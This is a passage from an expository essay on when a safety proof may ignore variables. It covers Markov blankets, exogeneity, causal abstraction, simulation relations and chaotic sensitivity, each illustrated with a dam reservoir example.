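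*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts Pearl's burglar alarm example. Movement sets off the alarm, and a power surge can too. A neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears it, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The Markov blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. If the owner knows the state of both, learning whether a burglar or a cat set off the alarm will not change her estimate of whether John will call.

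At the reservoir, the blanket of the next level h′ is h, w and u. If the engineer knows all three, learning of a storm does not help her predict h′ any better. But the storm can still raise h′ by raising the inflow w, so she can leave the storm out only if her proof allows for every inflow it could produce.

The blanket also depends on which variables the engineer has listed. Suppose the gate seal fails and an extra amount q escapes in each step, so that h′ is really h + w − u − q. The blanket should then include q. If she has not listed q, she will still get h, w and u, and she cannot tell from the calculation that the answer is incomplete, because every variable in every model has a blanket, however much the model leaves out.

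Some supporters of Karl Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living systems maintain themselves, nevertheless treat Markov blankets as physical boundaries that define where an organism or a mind ends. Bruineberg and colleagues object with the example of a doctor testing a patient's knee-jerk reflex. A hammer blow and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same nerve cells in the spine. Because the hammer is another cause of one of the command's effects, it belongs to the command's blanket, even though it is not part of the patient. If the analyst adds the tendon that the hammer strikes to the model, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket, although nothing about the patient has changed.

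Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries lie on a continuum. But they agree that drawing conclusions about real boundaries from a modelling tool is dangerous. An engineer has the same reason for caution, since she would have to list the right variables before she could use a blanket to decide which ones to ignore.

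### Exogeneity

Economists often use data collected under one policy to predict what will happen under another. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, called a variable exogenous for a given purpose if researchers can take it as given without losing relevant information. The journal version, *Exogeneity* (1983), distinguishes three grades. Suppose researchers want to know how y depends on x, and take x as given:

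| Grade | What it requires | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The process that generates x carries no information about how y depends on x | Estimating the relation from past data |
| Strong | Weak exogeneity, and past values of y do not help to predict x | Forecasting x first and then y from it, several steps ahead |
| Super | Weak exogeneity, and the relation stays the same when somebody changes how x comes about | Predicting the effects of a new policy |

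Only super exogeneity guarantees that a relation will survive a change of policy. Suppose a model predicts a reservoir's inflow from its release. Strong exogeneity of the release fails once the controller is running, because past inflows raise the level and the level determines the release. The model may still hold under a new gate rule, since super exogeneity does not require strong exogeneity, but the inflow must respond to releases as it did under the old rule.

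Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, an unfinished draft, argues that super exogeneity amounts to

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

In words, forcing x to take a value gives the same probabilities for y as observing that value. Pearl objects that the original definition relies on probability distributions, which do not contain causal information. Textbooks sometimes check exogeneity by asking whether the formulas for P(x) and P(y | x) share any parameters. Pearl shows that for two yes-or-no variables, the answer depends on notation. Every parameter in P(y | x) also appears in P(x) if an analyst writes the distribution as four joint probabilities, but none does if she writes it as one probability for x and two conditional probabilities for y.

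The reservoir model assumes instead that the release has no effect on the inflow, so P(w | do(u)) = P(w) for every u. Pearl's equation can still fail under this assumption. If storms both swell the river and cut the gate's power, observing a release of 0 can indicate a high inflow, although forcing a release of 0 would not raise the inflow. The worst-case proof holds without either condition, as long as w stays between 0 and 3 whatever the gate does.

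### Upstream operators who watch the gate

Suppose the operators of the upstream dam can see how much this one is releasing. They take a large release as a sign that there is room downstream, and let out more water themselves. The inflow becomes

w = v + k · u,

where v, between 0 and 3, is what would arrive with the gate shut, and k measures how strongly they respond. If k is 0.5, a release of 4 brings in an extra 2, so opening the gate fully removes only 2 on balance. When v is 3, the level rises by 1 in every step with the gate wide open. Starting from 7, it reaches 11 in four steps. The proof could tolerate a small k, because its first line has some slack, but not one this large.

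The inflow is no longer exogenous, because a variable inside the model now affects it. Past data may not show this. If all the records come from years when the reservoir was filling and the gate stayed shut, u was always 0 and w always equalled v. The records would look the same whether k was 0 or 0.5, however many years they covered.

Records in which the release varies can also mislead. Suppose the previous operators opened the gate fully in dry weather, when v was 1, to irrigate farms, and kept it shut in wet weather, when v was 3. With a k of 0.5, the inflow was 1 + 2 = 3 in dry weather and 3 + 0 = 3 in wet weather. An engineer reading the records would conclude that releases don't affect the inflow.

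Researchers often rule out such coincidences by assumption. The usual assumption is causal faithfulness, which Spirtes defines in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* as the condition that the only independencies among the variables are those implied by the causal Markov assumption. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) cites proofs that, in two common classes of model, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so values picked at random would almost never violate it. But a near-cancellation can hide an effect in a short record just as well as an exact one, and the values are not random when operators plan their releases around the weather.

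Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. A car might drive a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. If other motorists then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the million miles may no longer be good evidence of safety.

### What the criteria guarantee together

Taken together, the criteria support a conditional guarantee. Omitting a variable does no harm to a conclusion about an action if:

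- no causal path runs from the action through the omitted variable to a variable in the specification, except where the model already represents that path's effect, and
- the omitted variable does not confound anything the modellers estimated, meaning that it is not a hidden common cause of the quantities they compared.

A worst-case proof also needs input ranges that cover whatever the omitted variables can do. The results for a proof about the reservoir's level are:

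| Omitted variable | Path from the release to the level? | Can it stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's motor | Yes, and the model represents its effect | Yes, while the motor works normally |
| Upstream operators who watch the gate | Yes, through the inflow | No, unless they respond only weakly |
| Upstream operators who ignore the gate | No | Only if the range of w covers their largest surge |
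| Storms | No | Not if they cut the gate's power or influenced the releases in the records |
| The town | Only if its people can get the gate shut | Otherwise yes, even if the town floods |

The town can stay out only because this specification does not mention it.

### Checking for unknown paths

The conditions seem circular. To know that no path runs through an omitted variable, the engineer has to know which paths exist, and a graph of all of them would be the larger model she was trying to avoid. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* assumes that adding hidden variables eventually produces a causally sufficient set, but she can't use that assumption to recognise when she has added enough.

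Observational data also cannot show whether a variable can be left out. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that infinitely many causal models, each with different hidden variables, can explain the same distribution. Researchers may then choose the simplest model by assuming that there are no hidden variables. Like circumscription, this assumption is unsuitable for a safety proof because it can exclude variables that could affect safety.

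Data can sometimes reveal that a variable has been left out. Spirtes and colleagues assume that the exogenous variables in a causally sufficient structure are independent of one another, so they treat a correlation between two of them as a sign that the graph is incomplete. Finding no correlation is weaker evidence that the graph is complete, as the irrigation records show.

Experiments can do more, because the engineer does not need to know the paths beforehand. If she sets the release at random and the inflow responds, some path connects them. Randomising also removes any link between the weather and the release, so storms cannot bias the comparison. Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 3, and she chooses a release of 0 or 4 each day by tossing a coin. If k is 0.5, the average inflow will be about 2 higher on release days. With 50 days of each kind, the standard error of that difference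 is only about 0.17, so she would almost certainly detect the effect. If k were 0.02, the difference would be 0.08, and she would probably not notice it.

Even a well-run trial mainly measures average effects, while the proof depends on the worst case. Suppose the upstream operators respond on only one release day in 50, but then send an extra 5. The chance that they never respond during the trial's 50 release days is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. They might also respond only in a flood year, or change their practice after the trial. The engineer cannot safely keep the gate shut at a level of 9, so her trial leaves out some of the conditions she most needs to know about. If she records only the inflow and the level, she will also learn nothing about the town.

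Where engineers cannot experiment, they can use a check from epidemiology called a negative control. They look at an outcome that the action cannot affect but a suspected confounder can. Suppose the records show that inflow was 1 unit higher on release days. Either the upstream operators were responding to the releases, or the previous operators tended to open the gate in wet weather. A stream in the next valley gets the same rain but has no connection to the dam. If it also ran higher on release days, rain probably explains at least part of the difference. If it did not, rain becomes a less likely explanation and an upstream response a more likely one.

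This check detects only confounders that affect both valleys. For example, if a water company scheduled releases from both dams for the same days, the inflow would rise on release days and the stream would not, even if neither dam's operators reacted to the other dam. The engineers can calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the whole difference, but not whether one exists. They also have to be sure that opening the gate cannot affect the stream, which is itself a claim that no path connects them.

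## When does a coarse model faithfully stand for a finer one?

Modellers can lose information by merging variables as well as by leaving them out. Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease. Some experiments with patients' diets found that raising the total increased the risk, while others found that raising it reduced the risk. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) traces the conflict to two kinds of cholesterol within the total. On the medical view it cites, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) raises the risk and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the risk.

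Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through the problem with invented numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The overall risk of heart disease in Spirtes and Scheines's imaginary population is about 48 per cent. A treatment that brings someone's total cholesterol to medium can raise or lower her risk, depending on which kind of cholesterol it leaves high. Observing people whose total is already medium doesn't show the effect of either kind of treatment, because about 61 per cent of them have heart disease, which matches neither case. A randomised trial would produce a single figure, but the results wouldn't show that this figure depends on the treatment used. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the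 whole range of effects or admitting that the answer is unknown.

They then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease depends only on the total: 0.1 when it is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Setting the total to medium now has the same effect on heart disease however a doctor does it. But their example includes another disease that depends on HDL alone, with a risk of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of setting the total is still ambiguous for that disease. Whether merging two variables is harmful therefore depends on the outcome, and in a safety proof this means it depends on the specification.

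### Intervening before or after coarsening

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a general test, which they call an exact transformation. It needs a fine model L, a coarse model H and two maps. The map τ turns each fine state into a coarse one. The map ω turns each fine intervention on an agreed list into a coarse intervention. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i on the list,

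τ(P_L(do(i))) = P_H(do(ω(i))),

where P_L(do(i)) stands for the probabilities of the fine outcomes after i. On the left, the modeller intervenes in the fine model and then coarsens the result. On the right, she coarsens the intervention and carries it out in the coarse model. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

The map ω must also reach every coarse intervention and preserve order, so if one fine intervention adds to another, their coarse counterparts cannot conflict. Otherwise, a fine system with no intervention could correspond to a coarse system with one.

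Suppose the reservoir's gate is really two gates side by side, with openings a and b between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open). If each passes 2 units of water when fully open, the fine equation is h′ = h + w − 2a − 2b. The coarse model keeps only the total opening s = a + b, and its equation is h′ = h + w − 2s. Now suppose instead that the gates are unequal and pass 3 and 1, so the fine equation is h′ = h + w − 3a − b. With a level of 9 and an inflow of 3, the next levels are:

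| Openings (a, b) | Total s | Coarse model | Equal gates | Unequal gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

With equal gates the two routes always agree, because 2a + 2b = 2s. With unequal gates, a total opening of 1 can lower the next level to 9 or raise it to 11, which is over the limit. No equation that uses only s can be right in all three cases.

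Restricting the interventions can repair the coarse model. If a single motor always opens the unequal gates by the same amount, then a = b and the release is 4a, which is again 2s. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their transformations would stop being exact if the list of interventions grew. Ice that jams the larger gate shut effectively adds an intervention to the list, even though nobody chose it. A command to open both gates fully then releases 1 instead of 4.

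They also prove that if a modeller drops a variable that affects no others, the smaller model is an exact transformation of the larger one. An exact transformation can therefore leave out harms such as the flooded town.

### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations are too easy to find. Take a model of a dam and a model of a bakery, allow no interventions on either, and suppose that each has only one outcome with positive probability. If τ sends every state of one model to the likely outcome of the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of increasingly strict definitions:

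| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two routes agree for the listed interventions and the given probabilities |
| Uniform transformation | They can be made to agree whatever the probabilities of the fine model's exogenous variables |
| Abstraction | Every coarse state describes some fine state, and τ determines which interventions correspond |
| Strong abstraction | Every possible intervention on the coarse variables has a fine counterpart |
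| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable also summarises its own separate group of fine variables |

A uniform transformation suits the reservoir better than an exact one, because the engineers have no probabilities for the inflow.

Letting τ determine the interventions also prevents a modeller from hiding a difference between two models by pairing their interventions conveniently. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, a fine intervention matches a coarse one only if both leave exactly the same coarse states possible. Setting both gates fixes s, so it matches an intervention on s. Setting a to 1 and leaving b free allows s to be anywhere from 1 to 2. No intervention on s does that, so the coarse model can't be used to predict what happens when somebody opens only one gate.

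Total cholesterol fails these tests. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) finds that no abstraction of this kind exists in a version with yes-or-no variables, and tries to relax the requirement that merged values have the same effects. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that there may be no valid causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease if the interventions shift the average of one or the other. The two are correlated, so a causal graph needs an arrow between them, but an arrow in either direction gives wrong predictions.

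### Measuring the error

Few coarse models in science pass an exact test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. Earlier researchers had condensed wind speeds on a grid of locations into a single variable with a few values, and had done the same for sea temperatures. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, but the coarse model predicted the effects of wind on temperature only approximately.

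Beckers and colleagues measure the error as the largest gap between the two routes:

error = max over i and u of d( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ′(u), ω(i)) ).

Here u is a setting of the fine model's exogenous variables, L(u, i) is the state that results from intervention i in that setting, and d is a distance between coarse states. The map τ′ translates the exogenous variables, and the modeller may choose the translation that minimizes the error. H is an approximate abstraction with error α if the error is at most α, and an abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense if the error is zero.

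For the unequal gates, the two routes differ by |(3a + b) − 2(a + b)| = |a − b|, which is at most 1. An engineer can still use the coarse model if she keeps a margin of 1, because whenever it predicts a next level of at most 9, the real next level is at most 10. The controller's original rule either opens both gates fully or shuts them both, so the error is zero for that rule.

Beckers and colleagues also define average errors, which account for how people usually carry out an intervention. Someone who sets a room to 70°F expects the heater to warm it fairly evenly, especially if the heater has a fan. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) applies the same idea to cholesterol, where the error depends on whether doctors may prescribe any diet or only a few with similar effects. But the average error can be small even when a rare case is dangerous. If operators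 open the unequal gates equally 99 times in 100 and otherwise open only one of them fully, the average error is 0.01, although the largest is still 1.

Every version of the error depends on the distance d, which Beckers and colleagues let the modeller choose. They note that a modeller who doesn't care about a variable can give it a weight of zero. The coarse model can then be wrong about that variable by any amount without increasing the error, so a small error is evidence of accuracy only for the variables the modeller chose to count.

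### Simulation relations

Computer scientists who verify programs and controllers often ask less of a coarse model. They want only an over-approximation, which leaves out nothing the fine system can do. A simulation relation expresses this by linking each fine state to one or more coarse states that describe it. Write x → x′ if the fine system can move from x to x′ in one step, and c → c′ for a coarse step. The relation must meet two conditions:

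- Every fine starting state has a coarse starting state that describes it.
- If c describes x and x → x′, then c → c′ for some c′ that describes x′.

A bisimulation also requires the reverse, so that the fine system can match every coarse step.

The reservoir with its original controller has a simple coarse model with three states: Low for levels below 7, High for levels from 7 to 10, and Over for anything higher. The first two lines of the reservoir proof show that the next level is below 10 if the current state is Low and at most 9 if it is High, so the coarse model never reaches Over from either state.

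Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, automates this kind of reasoning. An analysis tool runs a program's calculations on sets of values, such as intervals, instead of single numbers. The choice of sets affects what the tool can prove. If it keeps only the interval from 0 to 10, it can't determine whether the controller will release 0 or 4, so it has to allow for a next level of 13. That bound is cautious but too weak to prove anything useful. Splitting the interval at 7 makes the proof succeed, and some tools find such splits automatically from failed proofs.

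Dalrymple and colleagues use a closely related condition to define what they call a sound abstraction. In their notation, X is the set of fine states and A the set of coarse ones. The function f : X → ΔX gives the probabilities of the next fine state, and g : A → ΔA does the same for coarse states. The relation a : X → PA gives the set of coarse states that describe a fine state. The abstraction is sound if

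f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where the function written first acts first. Taking a fine step and then coarsening must give a result that is covered by coarsening first and then taking a coarse step. These are the same two routes as in causal abstraction, with "is covered by" in place of "equals".

Strictly, the left side gives a distribution over sets of coarse states and the right side a set of distributions, and the footnote containing the definition does not explain how to compare them. Without probabilities the meaning is clearer. If F(x) is the set of possible next fine states and G(c) the set of possible next coarse states, the condition becomes

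a(F(x)) ⊆ G(a(x)),

where applying a function to a set means collecting the results for all its members. From a level of 8 the next level is between 4 and 7, so the left side is {Low, High}. The level of 8 is itself High, and the coarse steps from High also lead to {Low, High}. When each fine state has exactly one coarse description, as here, this is the same as the second condition for a simulation relation.

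### Which conclusions carry over?

Suppose a simulation relation holds, and call a coarse state bad if it describes any bad fine state. If the coarse system can never reach a bad state, neither can the fine one:

1. Suppose the fine system could reach a bad state by the steps x₀ → x₁ → … → xₙ, where xₙ is bad.
2. By the first condition, some coarse starting state c₀ describes x₀. Applying the second condition n times gives coarse steps c₀ → c₁ → … → cₙ, where each c describes the matching x.
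3. Then cₙ describes a bad fine state, so it is bad, and the coarse system can reach it. This contradicts the assumption.

The argument does not work for claims that something good is possible, because the coarse system may have behaviours that the fine one lacks. In the three-state reservoir model, High can follow High indefinitely, so a farmer who needs the level to stay at 7 or above for a week of daily steps might wrongly conclude that it can. In the fine model, the gate releases 4 at those levels and at most 3 flows in, so the level falls by at least 1 each day. Even if it starts at 10, it is at most 6 after four days. A bisimulation would rule out the false possibility, because the fine system would have to match every coarse step.

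### Accuracy and coverage

Causal abstraction requires a coarse model to be accurate, while simulation requires only that it include everything the fine model can do. The simulation requirement is easy to meet. A model in which any level can follow any other simulates every reservoir, but it cannot be used to prove that any of them is safe. An accurate model supports claims about both what is possible and what is impossible. But a model that is only approximately accurate may err on the dangerous side, as when the coarse gate model predicts 10 and the level reaches 11.

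If the engineer has a bound on an approximate model's largest error, she can use it to build a model that has coverage. For the unequal gates, she can replace the coarse equation with a range and let the next level be anything from h + w − 2s − 1 to h + w − 2s + 1. The new model covers every way of dividing the total between the gates, but it sometimes rejects a safe rule. She can't do this with an average error, because it doesn't limit how far off a single step can be. A safety proof requires coverage, and accuracy matters because it keeps the range narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

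### Learned abstractions

Researchers have recently tried to learn coarse models from data and bound their errors. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under regularity conditions, the error of its learned causal model shrinks in proportion to the quantity that training minimises. This error weights interventions by their probability, so the error on a rare intervention could still be large. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tests error measures on simulations where the fine model is available for comparison.

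Work on simulation relations comes closer to what a safety proof needs. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) builds an abstraction from data, using sets of probabilities instead of exact ones. If a simulation relation holds, a controller designed on the abstraction has a counterpart for the original system that meets the specification with at least the probability calculated on the abstraction. The difficult part is making the sets large enough for the relation to hold.

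These methods require much more computation as the number of variables grows. Dividing the reservoir's level into 100 intervals gives 100 coarse states, and dividing five more variables in the same way brings the total to a trillion. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes this growth as a common obstacle and studies abstractions that are finer in some regions than in others. For the reservoir, narrow intervals would be most useful near 7 and 10.

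Small errors can also add up over time. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) states a standard bound for coarse models that group states with nearly the same behaviour. If the mismatch within groups is at most ε, the value calculated for the best course of action is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before it. With ε at 0.001, the bound is 0.1 when γ is 0.99 and 1 when γ is 0.999. A bound of 1 is uninformative if the value is a probability of failure, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

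The method in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) gives exact guarantees on small to medium problems that already have a model. Neural networks can compress much richer observations without a model, but the paper's bound applies to them only if somebody can certify how much error the compression introduces. Delgrange reports that researchers have learned world models with measurable abstraction error, but that current estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. The warehouse robot in Delgrange's example breaks that assumption when it takes the shortcut. So far, the strongest guarantees are for systems that somebody has already modelled and that are far smaller than a town or an economy.

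### Where does the fine model come from?

All these definitions compare one model with another. If the engineer's detailed model of the valley omits the upstream dam, a coarse model can be a perfect abstraction of the detailed one and still miss a surge from the dam. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) assumes that none of a model's variables is fundamentally hidden, and Rubenstein and colleagues remark that there is no such thing as a correct model.

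Beckers and colleagues do consider a fine model that is slightly wrong. If its predictions differ from those of the correct fine model by at most α, an exact abstraction of it is off by at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which coarsening magnifies that difference. But they assume the two fine models have the same variables and differ only in their equations, so this result doesn't cover a missing dam either.

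The most ambitious proposal is to use physics as the fine model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety they would provide, and give one of the highest ranks to models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. They expect the computation to be immense, though modellers could divide it into stages, as scientists do when they describe fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They also concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Similarly, physical laws govern how water moves through the valley, but an engineer still has to find out whether there is a dam upstream.

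## Can a small output have large effects far outside the model?

A single message from an AI system, or one movement of a dam gate, might have large effects at places and times that no model covers. Even an engineer who knew every dam in the valley and every law of physics would have to measure the current state of the river, and her measurements would be slightly wrong. In some systems, such errors grow until the prediction is worthless, and the effects of a small action can grow in the same way.

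### How small differences grow

The standard example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, described a layer of fluid heated from below with three equations:

- dX/dt = −10X + 10Y
- dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y
- dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The equations contain no randomness, but in Lorenz's computer run the circulation reversed direction at irregular intervals and did not settle into a repeating pattern.

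Lorenz noticed that each peak of Z almost exactly determined the next one. He idealised the relation as a rule that takes a number M between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is below ½, and replaces it with 2 − 2M if it is above ½. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, 0.432, 0.864 and 0.272. After seven steps the gap has grown by a factor of 2⁷, from 0.001 to 0.128. In general, a small error ε becomes 2ᵏ · ε after k steps.

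The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. If two trajectories start a tiny distance d(0) apart and are d(t) apart at time t, the exponent is the long-run average growth rate

λ = lim (1/t) · ln(d(t)/d(0)),

where t goes to infinity and d(0) is small enough for the gap to stay small throughout. A positive λ means that small gaps grow exponentially, and a negative λ means that they shrink. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. An error of one millionth then doubles 20 times in 40 days and reaches 2²⁰/1,000,000, or about 1. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only ten more doublings, or 20 days.

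### The limit of weather prediction

Lorenz concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future are impossible without exact knowledge of the present. He did not know how distant that was, and said it could be a few days or a few centuries.

If errors take a fixed time to double, better measurements always allow forecasts to reach further ahead. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids cannot be predicted beyond a certain time, however accurate the measurements. As *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains, errors spread from small eddies to larger ones, and they double faster in smaller eddies. Suppose an error in the largest weather systems takes five days to ruin a forecast, an error one scale down takes 2.5 days to reach them, and each further step down in scale adds half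 as much time as the one before. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which never exceeds ten days, however small the eddy in which the error began. According to *The real butterfly effect*, Lorenz meant "the butterfly effect" to describe this limit, not ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions.

Meteorologists usually put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks, but they disagree about the figure and the mechanism. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large-scale features may often limit regional forecasts more than errors that spread up from the smallest scales. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues from a two-dimensional model that interactions among many variables can make large-scale motion more predictable. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful predictions of past weather to at least 33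 days, after machine learning was used to adjust the starting conditions. This shows that good enough starting conditions exist, but a forecaster would have to find them before the weather happened.

### Three claims about small causes

People who mention the butterfly effect may mean that one particular trajectory changes, that the long-run statistics change, or that the system leaves a safe region. These claims are independent, and a safety proof usually depends on whether the last one is true.

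Suppose the reservoir's inflow is w = 3M, where M follows Lorenz's doubling rule. If a butterfly shifts M by one millionth, the inflows look nothing like the original ones after about 20 steps, and the levels differ too. But M averages ½ from nearly every starting value, so the average inflow is still 1.5. Since the level cannot rise or fall forever, the gate must release as much as arrives on average, so it opens in 1.5/4, or 37.5 per cent, of steps with or without the butterfly. The level also stays at or below 10, because the three-line proof covers every sequence of inflows between 0 and 3.

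A lasting change to the valley can alter the statistics without creating danger. If farmers divert a third of the river, so that w = 2M, the gate opens in only a quarter of steps and the level still stays within its limit. The level can also leave the safe region when the dynamics aren't chaotic. If the inflow is 5 in every step, two reservoirs that start at 7.5 and 7.52 both rise by 1 per step with their gates open. They stay 0.02 apart, and both pass 10 on the third step.

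Lorenz's fluid shows the same separation. He proved that every trajectory of his equations eventually stays within a bounded region, even though neighbouring trajectories move apart inside it. He also remarked that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even when its details are not. An engineer can therefore prove that a chaotic system meets her specification if the specification allows the whole region in which the system moves. If the reservoir's limit were 9, the chaotic inflow would very probably push the level over it eventually. The butterfly could then change when the flood happened, and therefore who was on the bank at the time.

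### Influence that dies out

Differences can also shrink. In Lorenz's equations, the parameter set to 28 reflects how strongly the fluid is heated. If it is set below 1 instead, small disturbances die away and the fluid comes to rest. At 0.5, the slowest-decaying disturbances halve about every 1.5 units of the model's time.

A different gate rule would have this effect on the reservoir. Suppose the gate releases 40 per cent of the current level, so the next level is 0.6h + w. If two reservoirs receive the same inflows, the gap between their levels is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. A gap of 1 falls to about 0.006 in ten steps, and the Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.6, or about −0.51. The rule is also safe, since 0.6 × 10 + 3 = 9. An engineer who ignored last month's accidental release would still predict today's level almost exactly.

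Chance can erase influence as well. Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, imagines one coin that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and another that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Someone tosses one of them repeatedly, but switches to the other coin whenever a toss goes against the bias. This is a mixing Markov chain, a random process in which only the present state affects the next step and the starting state gradually ceases to matter. Each toss multiplies the influence of the starting coin by 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. After n tosses, the probability that the latest one matches the first coin's bias is

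½ + ½ · 0.96ⁿ.

For n = 100 this is about 50.8 per cent. The choice of starting coin changes the probability of heads on the hundredth toss by only 1.7 percentage points.

However, harm done along the way does not fade. Suppose each toss of the heads coin has a 1 per cent chance of causing a flood, and the tails coin never causes one. Starting with the heads coin instead of the tails coin leads to an average of 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 25 more tosses of the heads coin, and therefore 0.25 more floods. Nearly all this difference arises in the first hundred tosses, and later tosses add only about 0.004. An engineer who knew the rate of decay could stop her model at 100 tosses and add 0.004 as a margin.

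That would be a principled reason to leave out the distant future, but it requires a known rate and no irreversible changes. If the process has two states that it can never leave, such as a standing dam and a ruined one, an early nudge towards either can have a permanent effect.

### Lenman's argument from cluelessness

Philosophers have asked whether ordinary actions have lasting effects of this kind. In 2000, James Lenman used the possibility to argue against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. In a story that Shiller quotes, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her looked like the better act, but its consequences included millions of deaths.

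Minor acts can also affect who is born. If someone delays a stranger by a few seconds, the stranger may conceive a different child that night. The lives of that child and all the child's descendants are then consequences of the delay. Lenman concluded that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of their acts, so they have no idea which acts will turn out best.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, rejects the reply that effects fade like ripples on a pond, which she thinks is implausible because each changed life changes others. She also rejects the reply that good and bad effects cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, their sum will typically be about 80 away from zero, far larger than a foreseeable benefit of 1. This typical distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

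She argues instead that the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but not helping her might too, and any story about how one act leads to the dictator has an equally plausible counterpart for the other. A person should give the two possibilities equal probability, so the dictator doesn't affect which act has the higher expected value.

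This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does contradict itself. For a book drawn from an unfamiliar shelf, it assigns a red cover a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much lower probability if each colour counts separately. Greaves replies that people need some restricted version of the principle anyway, for example to interpret medical trials. She admits that nobody has stated the right restriction, but thinks the restricted principle would clearly apply to the case of the old lady.

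### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness. She thinks a harder kind, complex cluelessness, arises when there are systematic reasons to expect one act to have better unforeseen effects, systematic reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference does not apply. She explores the idea that a person in this position should hold a set of probability functions, and the best act may differ from one function to another.

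*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. *Consequentialism and cluelessness* argues instead that invisible stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

Shiller disputes the premise that the effects are lasting. If many events are truly random, an act selects a vast collection of possible futures, and he argues that this collection will look much like the one an alternative act would have selected. Sparing the woman made Hitler himself possible without making a genocidal dictator noticeably more likely. Similarly, placing a card on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance of drawing it. The argument depends on physics containing real chance and on later chance events thoroughly erasing an act's effect on the odds. Shiller accepts that some special actions have lasting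 effects.

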